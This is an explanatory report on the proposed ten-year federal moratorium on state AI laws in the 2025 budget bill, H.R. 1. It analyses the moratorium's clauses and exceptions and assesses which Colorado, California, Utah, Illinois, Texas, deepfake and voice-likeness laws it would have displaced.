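# Which state AI laws the proposed federal moratorium would have displaced

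## What did the moratorium forbid, and what did it exempt?

The AI moratorium was a provision of H.R. 1, the Republican budget bill called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The U.S. House of Representatives passed the bill on May 22, 2025, with the moratorium as section 43201(c). The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, three days before President Trump signed the bill. No court ever interpreted the moratorium, so every account of its reach is based on a reading of the text.

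The moratorium was in the same section of H.R. 1 as $500 million for the Department of Commerce to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. H.R. 1 moved through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass fiscal legislation by simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions from such bills if their budget effect is nil or merely incidental, so supporters could point to the $500 million as the fiscal program to which the moratorium belonged.

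### Preemption

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. Congress can do this expressly, by specifying in a statute which state laws are displaced, and courts can also infer preemption where federal regulation fills an entire field. The moratorium was express preemption, but it would not have replaced the state AI rules with federal ones.

Commentators disagree about whether the moratorium had a precedent. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) compares it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services but left them their rules on airport zoning and pilot licensing. Bullock argues that a ban on all state regulation of airplanes would have been out of the question. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025), who support the moratorium, cite the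 Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a case in which Congress preempted state law without replacing it. They are right, but that act barred only certain state taxes on the internet, while the moratorium covered nearly every kind of state measure aimed at a technology.

### The ban, clause by clause

The moratorium would have barred states and localities from enforcing covered laws for ten years from enactment, until July 2035. It would not have repealed any statute or stopped a legislature from passing a new one. Frazier and Thierer write that the measure would have prevented states from "making or enforcing" AI-specific rules, but the operative sentence uses only the verb "enforce". The text also did not make the conduct that those laws prohibited lawful in the meantime, so a state might have tried to pursue recent breaches once the ten years were up.

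The moratorium's effect on private lawsuits is less clear. It applied to states and their subdivisions, not to consumers who sue companies. But the drafters listed "civil liability" among the burdens a state could not place only on AI, which suggests they expected the moratorium to reach at least some private claims.

The ban covered only state and local laws, meaning those "of that State or a political subdivision thereof". That wording came from a late amendment, one of a batch of technical changes the House Rules Committee printed in *House Report 119-113* (2025). Without it, a company could have argued that the ban also barred a state attorney general from suing under a federal statute.

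The moratorium would have covered only laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI. The committee text that went to the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025 had only "regulating". The longer phrase probably changes little, since "otherwise" treats limiting and restricting as kinds of regulating. Neither version defines "regulating". Frazier and Thierer think the word would at a minimum have covered design, performance or documentation standards set specifically for AI, and they leave open whether it reached general laws that affect AI only incidentally. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, finds that the word could be read much more broadly, to include laws on AI's developers, applications and outputs. Courts sometimes resolve such doubts through a presumption against preemption, though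 lawyers debate whether it applies to an express ban.

The House also added the words "entered into interstate commerce" between the committee text and the floor vote. Haykel reads them as exempting the rules that states set for their own use of AI, and so thinks the moratorium was unlikely to displace a New Hampshire law that bars state agencies from using AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public. This reading is shaky because the words describe the AI system, not its user. A chatbot that a New Hampshire agency licenses from a California company has entered interstate commerce just as much as one that a bank licenses. Haykel partly concedes this when discussing a Maine law on facial surveillance by government, which might have been displaced because it forbids agreements with outside suppliers. The phrase more clearly protects rules on systems that a state builds and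 runs for itself.

Three categories of technology were covered, and the bill contains a definition of each:

- An *artificial intelligence model* is a software component that implements AI technology and uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs.
- An *artificial intelligence system* is any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. The committee text also listed software and applications. Their removal probably matters little, because most software is a tool or a utility of some kind.
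- An *automated decision system* is any computer process that boils its analysis down to a simple result, such as a score, a category or a recommendation, in order "to materially influence or replace human decision making". The process may rest on AI or machine learning, but statistical modeling or data analytics will also do.

The drafters took their definition of "artificial intelligence" from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which defines it, roughly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives that people have set.

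"Automated decision system" is by far the broadest of the three definitions, because the process need not involve AI. A credit score computed from a traditional statistical formula fits, since it is a number that comes from statistical modeling and that a lender relies on. Haykel adds that the definitions together might cover the algorithms that social media companies use.

### The exceptions

The drafters put the exceptions in a "rule of construction", a list of laws whose enforcement the ban did not prohibit.

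The moratorium would have let states enforce a law whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or help its deployment. It would also have spared laws that streamlined licensing, permitting, zoning, procurement or reporting in a way that made AI easier to adopt. A law had to have the required effect as well as the purpose. One example would be a statute that let companies test AI products under relaxed rules.

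To qualify for the exception for general laws, a law could not impose on AI any substantive design, performance, data-handling, documentation, civil liability, taxation, fee, "or other requirement" unless federal law imposed the requirement or it passed the comparable-functions test. To pass, the requirement had to come from a generally applicable law, one that governs conduct whatever technology is used, and that law had to impose it "in the same manner" on non-AI models and systems that "provide comparable functions". Frazier and Thierer give the example of a general ban on deceptive practices, which would bind a company whether or not its product used AI.

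The comparison, however, is with other "models and systems", and the text doesn't mention people who do the same job. It also excludes automated decision systems from the comparison group. Because that category is so broad, a court looking for a non-AI counterpart to a résumé-ranking program might have found little beyond simple software that applies fixed rules.

To be exempt, fees and bonds had to be reasonable and based on cost, and they had to treat AI the same as other systems that perform comparable functions.

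The final exception, which the committee text lacked, let states keep enforcing any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". It applies to individual provisions, whereas the other exceptions apply to a whole "law or regulation". If a statute had one criminal clause and ten civil ones, the state could have kept enforcing the criminal clause but would have needed another ground for enforcing the rest. Nothing in the House text barred a legislature from attaching a misdemeanor to a civil rule to try to save it.

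### Putting a statute to the test

The clauses can be turned into six questions to put to any state law:

1. Is a state or locality enforcing its own law? If the law is federal, the moratorium does not apply.
2. Does the law limit, restrict or otherwise regulate an AI model, an AI system or an automated decision system in interstate commerce? If not, the state may enforce it.
3. Does breaking the provision carry a criminal penalty? To that extent, the state may enforce it.
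4. Is the law's primary purpose and effect to help AI deployment or streamline the procedures around it? If so, the state may enforce it.
5. Does the law place a substantive requirement on AI? If so, the requirement must pass the comparable-functions test.
6. Does the law impose a fee or bond? If so, the charge must be reasonable, based on cost and equal for AI and its counterparts.

This order follows a lenient reading, under which a law survives if it eases deployment or if its requirements and fees treat AI like everything else. The drafters joined these conditions with "and", and lawyers disagreed over whether a law had to meet all of them.

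Illinois House Bill 3773, for example, added rules on AI to the state's Human Rights Act in August 2024. It bars employers from using AI in employment decisions if it causes discrimination against protected classes, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for those classes. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for such decisions. This state law restricts the use of hiring software, which vendors sell across state lines. The criminal exception does not cover it because a breach is a civil-rights violation, not a crime. It also would not qualify as a law whose primary purpose is to ease the spread of AI.

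The statute's duties fare differently under the remaining test, comparable functions. The notice duty plainly fails, because an employer who ranks applicants without AI owes no such notice. The ban on discriminatory use has a stronger case, since Illinois employers may not discriminate by other means either. It could still fail, because the legislature wrote it for AI, and placing an AI-specific clause in a general act does not obviously make its requirement general. Haykel rates the whole measure as likely to be displaced, which is hard to dispute for the notice duty. Losing the discrimination ban would have mattered less in practice if Illinois could still have brought the same case under the older, general wording of the Human Rights Act.

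### From a ban to a funding condition

The House text was the second of several versions, and people arguing about "the moratorium" in June 2025 were sometimes referring to different ones.

| Date (2025) | Version | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| May | House committee text | Ten-year ban on enforcing laws "regulating" AI; no interstate-commerce wording; no criminal exception |
| May 22 | House-passed text (the moratorium) | Adds "limiting, restricting", the interstate-commerce wording and the criminal exception |
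| June 5 | Senate Commerce Committee text | Ten-year pause as a condition of federal broadband grants; no criminal exception, as Haykel noted |
| By June 25 | Revision by Sen. Ted Cruz | Presented as a voluntary "temporary pause" tied only to a new $500 million fund |
| June 29 | Blackburn-Cruz compromise | Pause of five years; names kinds of law to be spared |
| July 1 | Senate vote, 99–1 | Strikes the section from the bill |

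The largest change came on June 5, when the Senate text replaced a direct ban, which would have bound every state, with a condition on federal funding. A state that declined the money could have kept enforcing its AI laws. The money was from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, through which the Commerce Department makes grants to 56 states and territories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). The Senate text, which the advocacy group TCAI reprinted in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), required each state to certify that it was complying with the pause before it could receive BEAD funds. It also allowed the department to "deobligate", or take back, grants from a state that broke the pause.

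The Senate text also loosened the exception for general laws. It replaced the comparable-functions test with "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", and did not require the law to treat AI and comparable non-AI systems alike. Haykel overlooks this difference in describing the two chambers' versions as largely similar apart from the criminal exception. An ordinary consumer-protection statute was more likely to survive under the Senate wording.

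How free the states' choice was depended on how much money they stood to lose. Divided evenly among 56 recipients, the new $500 million comes to about $9 million each, and the existing $42.45 billion program to about $758 million each. Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said that only the new money was at stake, and in late June he revised the text to match, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025). His opponents on the committee called the text a backdoor to the entire program. They argued in a memo that the bar on payments under "this section" covered the whole broadband statute, and that any grant the department took back and reissued would carry the new conditions.

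Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reports that the two sides were closer by June 30 but still disagreed. Cruz's office said a state put its existing grant at risk only if it took the extra money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, replied that the commerce secretary could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until the state took the money. Even if Cruz's office was right, a state that chose to accept a share of the $500 million and later enforced a forbidden law could have lost far more than that share.

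The provision cleared the Byrd rule but lacked votes. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and some disliked the risk to broadband grants. Marsha Blackburn, Republican of Tennessee, negotiated the compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it and offered an amendment, with Cantwell's support, to remove the section. The Senate adopted the amendment at 4:24 a.m. on July 1. The floor log of the Senate Press Gallery (2025) records a single vote against it, from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, so Cruz also voted to remove the provision.

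President Trump revived the funding condition without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order that links states' eligibility for some broadband money to their AI laws, according to ISE Magazine's *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding*.

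## Which laws written to regulate AI would have become unenforceable?

Supporters and opponents of the moratorium mostly agreed that it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that place duties specifically on AI. These include the best-known AI statutes of Colorado, California, Utah and Illinois. The clearest disagreement was between two opponents, over the rules that states set for their own agencies.

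Both opponents listed affected statutes. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* groups its examples under six headings, from AI governance to copied voices. It usually states that a law would become unenforceable without explaining why. It also blends versions of the bill. It treats laws with criminal penalties as exempt, but neither of the texts it describes, the House committee's and the Senate's of June 5, had an exception for them.

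Of the 16 laws that Haykel rates, the moratorium's blocking six is "likely", eight "possible" and two "unlikely". Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which published the ratings, opposed the moratorium and has received money from Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network. Haykel typically identifies the restriction that a law places on AI without working through the exceptions.

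A third analysis, *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, is by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. It sorts laws by type, so its column below gives MultiState's view of the type each statute belongs to.

| Law | Cantwell | Haykel | MultiState |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) | Blocked | Likely | Almost certainly blocked |
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Blocked | Likely | Not covered |
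| California SB 942 (AI labels) | Blocked | Likely | Almost certainly blocked |
| Utah SB 149 (AI disclosure) | Blocked | Likely | Almost certainly blocked |
| Illinois HB 3773 (hiring) | Not covered | Likely | Almost certainly blocked |
| Bans on rent-setting algorithms | Blocked | Not covered | Almost certainly blocked |
| Rules on state agencies' AI | Blocked for commercial AI | Unlikely or possible | Probably allowed |

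### The Colorado AI Act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the first comprehensive state law on AI. It applied to "high-risk" systems, defined as those that make, or are "a substantial factor in making", a consequential decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care (Brookings, *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress*, 2025). The act required developers of these systems, and the businesses that used them ("deployers"), to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that followed specified steps was presumed to have taken such care. The act's other requirements included impact assessments and risk-management policies.

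A high-risk system would nearly always have counted as an automated decision system under the moratorium, because a tool that is a substantial factor in a decision materially influences it. Haykel bases the "likely" rating on the liability the act created for developers. The case for preemption is stronger, because impact assessments are also a documentation requirement, a category the moratorium listed separately.

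No exception would have saved these duties. They were civil, and their purpose was to prevent discrimination, not to speed up deployment. They would also have failed the comparable-functions test, because the act imposed no such duties on a lender that scored applicants with a simple fixed formula.

The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, so the moratorium would have frozen it before any company had to comply. Polis supported the moratorium anyway. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) quotes him as wanting to "give Congress a chance" to write protections for all 50 states.

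### Disclosure laws in California and Utah

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites. They had until January 1, 2026 to publish the data's sources and types, its copyright and licensing status, and any use of synthetic data. The moratorium expressly covered documentation, and the duty applies only to companies that developed a generative system, so California would have had difficulty arguing that the law regulates websites rather than AI.

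California's SB 942 requires certain providers of generative AI to put a conspicuous label and an embedded one on the images, video and audio their systems make. They must also offer a free tool that helps people identify such content. In discussing a Wisconsin law on political advertising, Haykel suggests that courts might separate rules on AI's outputs from rules on AI itself. That argument would be weak for SB 942, because providers have to build the embedded labeling into their systems, which is a design requirement. The comparable-functions test would not help either, since ordinary photo-editing software can produce an equally misleading picture that needs no label. SB 942 carries civil penalties, so the criminal exception would not apply. Cantwell gives its start date as January 1, 2026, but AI Law Tracker, a compliance site, now lists August 2, 2026.

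Utah's SB 149 had been in force since May 1, 2024. It requires certain businesses to tell consumers that they are interacting with generative AI, and all others to say so when a consumer asks. It also creates civil liability for consumer-protection violations that involve AI. The moratorium would have covered both the disclosure duty and the liability, either by name or as an "other requirement". Utah could have kept the act's Office of AI Policy, since running an office does not in itself restrict AI. Brookings reported that two bills in 2025 narrowed the disclosure duty and moved the act's expiry from May 2025 to 2027. The ten-year moratorium would therefore have applied until the act expired, unless Utah extended the act again.

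### Hiring and rent-setting

The moratorium would have frozen at least the notice duty in Illinois's HB 3773, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. Illinois's Video Interview Act, written in 2019, years before ChatGPT, requires employers who use AI to assess recorded interviews to tell applicants, explain how the evaluation works and get consent. Haykel rates this law "likely" too.

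A similar local law is on neither list. Brookings describes a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI screening tools and notice to job applicants, who may request an alternative process. The moratorium covered cities, and its definition of an automated decision system closely follows the city's definition of a hiring tool, so the audit rule would probably have become unenforceable.

Bans on rent-setting algorithms target software that recommends rents to landlords, often using private data about the local market. A recommended rent is a simple output that influences a human decision, so the moratorium would have covered the software even if it used ordinary statistics. The bans apply only to such software, and without them, general antitrust law would have been the main alternative. Cantwell lists enacted bans in San Francisco, Philadelphia, Minneapolis and Colorado. MultiState's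 *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025) adds Berkeley but does not mention a Colorado ban.

### The Texas act

Texas enacted its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act on June 22, 2025, nine days before the Senate vote. Neither Cantwell nor Haykel covers it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) warned that the moratorium could override the act, and the legal blog Regulatory Oversight wrote that the House measure would preempt enforcement of state AI laws in general. Neither the firm nor the blog applied the moratorium's clauses to the Texas act, so the interpretation that follows is this report's own.

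The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits developing or deploying AI to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, or to infringe constitutional rights. It also bans systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. These rules restrict only AI systems. The penalties are civil, up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure, so the moratorium's exception for laws with criminal penalties would not have applied. Texas could still have prosecuted the underlying crimes under its criminal code.

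The ban on discrimination would have had a better chance of remaining enforceable than the rest, because the moratorium spared requirements that federal law imposes. Ropes & Gray describe the ban as covering discrimination that already violates state or federal law. MultiState adds that worse results for a protected group do not by themselves prove the intent the act requires. Texas could have argued that the ban adds no requirement where it repeats federal civil-rights law. A company would have replied that the Texas penalties are new and that the moratorium treated civil liability itself as a requirement. The company would probably have had the stronger argument.

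Other duties would more easily have become unenforceable. Health-care providers must tell patients when they use AI. Companies must give the attorney general "high-level" information on request, according to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*.

The act's regulatory sandbox would probably have survived. It lets approved companies test AI for up to 36 months with relief from some licensing rules, the kind of help the moratorium was meant to protect. The relevant exception depends on the primary purpose and effect of a "law or regulation", so a court might have judged the act as a whole and refused the exception. Even then, Texas could have kept waiving its own licensing rules, because a waiver doesn't restrict AI. The quarterly reports participants must submit would have been easier to challenge.

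The act took effect on January 1, 2026. If the House text had become law, Texas could not have enforced most of the act until July 2035.

### Rules on the states' own use of AI

Cantwell and Haykel disagree about how the moratorium would have applied to a state's rules for its own government. Cantwell thought that states could still have enforced rules on AI they developed themselves, but not rules on how they buy and use commercial AI. Maryland's 2024 AI governance act, for example, requires agencies to assess the impact of high-risk AI and bars them from buying systems that do not meet its standards. A New York law requires state agencies to disclose the automated tools they use in employment decisions.

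The two analyses disagree about HB 1688, the New Hampshire law on state agencies' use of AI. Cantwell lists it among the laws the moratorium would block. Haykel rates it "unlikely" to be affected, along with a California law on state agencies' generative AI, because neither appears to regulate AI in interstate commerce. MultiState also expected laws on agencies' use of AI to remain enforceable. But the consumer group Public Citizen, in its *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium*, expected the moratorium to block a Kentucky law on disclosing government use of AI.

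Cantwell's distinction fits the interstate-commerce wording better, since most agencies buy their systems from companies that sell nationwide. But the states also had a defense that neither document mentions. The Supreme Court has held in a labor case that preemption did not apply to a state acting as an ordinary buyer, because the state was not regulating. A state that refused to buy a product, or limited how its own staff used it, could have made the same argument. The defense is weaker for a standing statute like Maryland's, which sets policy for all future purchases.

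Even if a state had lost in court, little might have changed, because the moratorium would not have forced any agency to buy AI, and a governor could have achieved much the same result by instructing agencies not to use certain tools. Residents would have lost more, because they could no longer have relied on courts to make an unwilling agency follow the statute.

### Later laws and the number affected

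The moratorium would have applied to both existing and new state laws throughout its ten years. California's SB 53, enacted later in 2025, would therefore have been unenforceable from the start. It imposes broad reporting duties on developers of large and "frontier" (most advanced) AI models. New York's RAISE Act, another safety law for frontier developers, would also have been unenforceable. Frazier and Thierer cited the RAISE bill as a reason for the moratorium, arguing that state-specific reporting and audit rules would quickly become expensive, especially for startups. New York has since enacted the bill, and AI Law Tracker gives its start date as January 1, 2027.

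Cantwell thought states would be unlikely to pass AI laws that they could not enforce. If so, the moratorium would also have deterred states from passing some new laws, which a list of statutes would not include.

Counts of the laws at risk vary widely because they measure different things. The largest figure in common use is more than 1,000. Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, a law-firm briefing, states that the moratorium would preempt more than 1,000 pending bills as well as existing laws in five states. But most bills fail; in 2024, state legislators introduced 635 AI-related bills and enacted 99, according to MultiState.

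Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that a Public Citizen analysis found the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 enacted "automation-related" laws. They range from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles. Public Citizen, which campaigned against the moratorium, called its list preliminary and incomplete and based it on a broad reading of the moratorium's text, so the 200 is best understood as a count of laws that the moratorium might have affected.

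MultiState's count is narrower and covers only 2025. States had enacted 136 AI-related laws that year by late November, and 26 of them placed any mandate on private companies that develop or deploy AI. MultiState classifies most of the 26 under narrow fields such as health care and chatbots, though at one point it calls them all "broad". The moratorium would also have reached some of the other 110, since many regulate deepfakes or government use of AI. The 26 also exclude laws from earlier years, such as the Colorado AI Act, AB 2013 and SB 942. The figure is a fair measure of how much new regulation companies faced from 2025 laws, but it understates the number of laws that the moratorium would have frozen.

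### What happened to the Colorado AI Act

The Colorado AI Act never took effect, even though the moratorium failed. Colorado first postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. On April 9, 2026, xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, sued in federal court to block the act as unconstitutional. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. This was the department's first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

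The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The act required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups defined by traits such as race and sex, and it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument is unrelated to preemption because it depends on the act's provisions on discrimination, whereas the moratorium would have blocked the act regardless of them.

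Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court ordered a halt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the court accepted a joint motion from xAI and the attorney general. The court did not rule on whether the act was constitutional. An article for the Washington Legal Foundation therefore overstates the result by counting it as the first victory for the AI Litigation Task Force, which the department created under President Trump's December 2025 executive order.

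The order bars the attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, and it also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. In one respect it protects companies more than the moratorium would have, because it sets no date after which Colorado may pursue those violations, while the moratorium's text did not rule out a state pursuing old violations after ten years.

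Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It drops the duty of care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine set out what remains:

- Developers must give deployers technical documentation, including known risks and the categories of training data.
- Deployers must tell people when automated technology will materially influence a consequential decision about them.
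- After an unfavorable decision, a deployer has 30 days to explain it and the technology's role in it.
- The person may then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human review the decision, where that is commercially reasonable.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such technology.

The moratorium would have made this milder law unenforceable too. The law's central phrase, "materially influence", also appears in the moratorium's definition of an automated decision system. The law also excludes calculators and spreadsheets without machine learning, so it does not impose the same duties on some of the simpler tools that a court would have compared with AI.

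The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. In October 2026, enforcement was still on hold, xAI's case was continuing, and a hearing on the attorney general's proposed rules was set for October 26 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Technology, banking and other business groups have asked the attorney general to revisit the rules, citing possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*).

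## Would laws on deepfakes, election advertising and copied voices have survived?

Under the House text, states could have kept prosecuting crimes that involve deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, audio and video made with AI. The civil lawsuits and fines in many of the same laws were at risk. States could have defended some of these laws, but not the Colorado AI Act, by arguing that they restrict what people publish and place no duties on the company that built the AI system.

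### Criminal and civil penalties

The House Rules Committee added the criminal exception shortly before the floor vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. The exception's phrase "to the extent that" is ambiguous when one provision carries both criminal and civil penalties. It could exempt the whole provision, or it could exempt only criminal prosecution and leave the civil penalties subject to the ban. The second reading is more natural because the phrase would otherwise add little.

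Virginia's HB 2124, which the governor approved in March 2025, has this mixed form. It covers "synthetic digital content", meaning AI-made content that realistically but falsely depicts a person. The Virginia General Assembly's *Virginia House Bill HB2124* (2025) makes it a separate misdemeanor to use such content to commit a fraud offense. The same section lets the person depicted sue the offender for actual damages and attorney's fees.

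Haykel treats the act's misdemeanor as exempt and its civil claim as possibly displaced. Virginia could have replied that both penalties follow from violating the same section, and that a private lawsuit is not enforcement by the state. The first reply depends on the less natural reading of the exception. The second is more promising, although the moratorium's reference to "civil liability" counts against it.

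HB 2124 also changed Virginia's older laws on insults and defamation so that "words" includes synthetic digital content. These changes had a better chance of surviving as civil rules because they treated an AI-made insult the same as a spoken or written one.

The criminal exception would have preserved little of practical value in Virginia. The Virginia Office of the Attorney General's *Synthetic Digital Content Workgroup Report per Chapter 407 Enactment Clause 2* (January 2026) found that the new misdemeanor would rarely affect a sentence, since many frauds are already felonies. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the content was synthetic, almost certainly with expert testimony. The ordinary fraud statutes don't require that proof, and Virginia could have used them even under the moratorium. The misdemeanor and the civil claim also could not take effect unless the legislature passed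 them again in 2026, so Virginia had neither to enforce when the Senate voted.

The Senate's June 5 text lacked the criminal exception, so a state that accepted its conditions might also have had to stop prosecuting AI-specific crimes.

### Sexual deepfakes

Cantwell makes the same distinction for sexually explicit deepfakes, saying that states could still prosecute people who spread them but victims would lose their right to sue. A victim would then depend on a prosecutor being willing to bring a case.

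A Washington law lets people sue anyone who discloses, or threatens to disclose, a "digitized" intimate image that identifies them. Cantwell allows that this law might survive as "content-neutral". The moratorium doesn't use that term, which comes from free-speech law and describes rules that apply regardless of what a speaker says. Whether the law is neutral about technology is more relevant. If it also covers images that someone fabricates by hand in a photo editor, Washington could have argued that it treats AI and comparable software alike.

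California requires social media platforms to let people report sexually explicit deepfakes and to remove those that meet the law's criteria. Cantwell lists this as a law that lets victims sue, but the duties Cantwell describes fall on platforms and apply after someone has posted the image. A platform can comply without changing the AI system that produced the image, so California could have argued that the law regulates image hosting, not AI.

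### Election advertising

Cantwell lists election-deepfake laws in Washington, Montana and Arizona, and Haykel covers one in Wisconsin. All four require a disclosure and rely on civil enforcement, so the criminal exception would not have applied to them.

| State | When a disclosure is required | How the law is enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | AI has altered a candidate's appearance, speech or conduct | The candidate may sue for an injunction or damages |
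| Montana | Someone distributes an election deepfake within 60 days of an election | A candidate or party may sue; the elections regulator may impose civil penalties |
| Arizona | Someone creates and distributes a deceptive deepfake of a candidate within 90 days before an election | Civil penalty |
| Wisconsin (AB 664) | A paid political audio or video message uses synthetic media | Civil liability |

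Cantwell says that election laws without criminal penalties could not be enforced. Haykel is less sure, rating the Wisconsin law "possible" and noting that it may regulate only AI's outputs.

The states had a good argument that such laws do not regulate AI itself. A finished campaign video is not an AI model, an AI system or an automated decision system. The campaign complies by adding a notice to its advertisement, and the company that made the video generator does not have to change, test or document anything.

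A company or campaign challenging the law would have pointed to the ban's broad wording, "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating". The duty arises only because someone used AI, so the law arguably restricts that use. Illinois's hiring law also regulates the user rather than the developer, and the ban almost certainly covered it. However, Illinois regulates a decision that an employer uses AI to make, whereas the election laws apply to a recording that already exists. That difference favors the states, but a court could easily have ruled against them.

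If the states had lost this argument, the exception for general laws would probably not have saved their laws. Montana, for example, requires a label stating that the recording "has been significantly edited by artificial intelligence". A campaign that produced the same falsehood with ordinary editing software would have no reason to use that label, so the law treats AI differently from other tools.

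Election-deepfake laws also face First Amendment challenges. In August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge struck down on free-speech grounds California's AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI-made election content. The ruling does not bind courts in other states. California's law also prohibited some content outright, while the four laws above allow a campaign to publish a deepfake with the required disclosure.

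### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, which took effect on July 1, 2024, caused the most trouble for the moratorium in the Senate. Illinois had regulated AI in job interviews since 2019, although Fowler and Fowler (2025) call the Tennessee act the first AI-focused state law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) describes it more narrowly, as a statute focused on AI-generated copies of voices.

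The act amends Tennessee's right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. A 1984 statute had made a person's name, photograph and likeness a form of property. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024) added the voice, which it defines as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the actual voice or a simulation. The amended statute makes a person liable for:

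- knowingly using someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness without consent to advertise, sell or raise funds;
- making someone's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the use is unauthorized; or
- distributing an algorithm, software or other tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that this is unauthorized.

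Both the artist and a record company with an exclusive contract can sue. The act exempts news, criticism, parody and some other uses to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

The statute also has a criminal penalty, which neither Cantwell nor Haykel mentions. The marked-up text in Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) shows that anyone who commits "unauthorized use" under the liability clause is guilty of a Class A misdemeanor. In 2024 the legislature left this sentence unchanged but rewrote the liability clause, so the crime now extends to voices. Under the House text, Tennessee could therefore have prosecuted a company that put a cloned voice in an advertisement. It is less certain that the state could have prosecuted the makers of cloning software, because distributing a tool is not obviously a "use" of someone's voice.

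Prosecution would have been a poor substitute for the act's civil remedies, because a singer whose cloned voice is used in a song on a streaming service wants a court order to take the song down, along with damages and the infringer's profits. The survival of those remedies would have depended on whether the act counted as a law about AI or as a general law about property.

Cantwell thinks digital replica laws could be preempted because they "specifically call out AI". This is wrong for Tennessee's act, which never uses the words "artificial intelligence". Haykel argues that the act regulates AI by restricting its use to imitate a person, and rates preemption "possible". Haykel thinks the outcome would depend on whether a court looked only at the 2024 amendments or at the whole publicity statute.

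If the court looked at the whole statute, Tennessee could have argued that the legislature had merely closed a gap in an old property right. Without such a law, Fowler and Fowler write, anyone could release new songs that mimic a famous singer's voice without legal consequences. The new protection also isn't limited to machines. Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds* notes that the definition of "voice" may extend to humans who imitate other artists, such as cover bands.

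This argument fits the comparable-functions test well because the text of the ELVIS Act treats AI and other means of copying a voice alike. Even the rule on tools covers any "technology, service, or device". A court might still have doubted that this rule passed the test, since few products other than AI exist mainly to reproduce a particular person's voice. The rules on using and publishing a voice were more likely to survive. This assumes the lenient reading of the exceptions. If a law also had to have the primary purpose of helping AI deployment, the ELVIS Act would have failed.

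Illinois's 2024 digital replica law is easier to describe as AI-specific than Utah's Abuse of Personal Identity Act. The Illinois law lets people sue over unauthorized copies made with generative AI, while Utah's covers generative AI along with "any other technological means".

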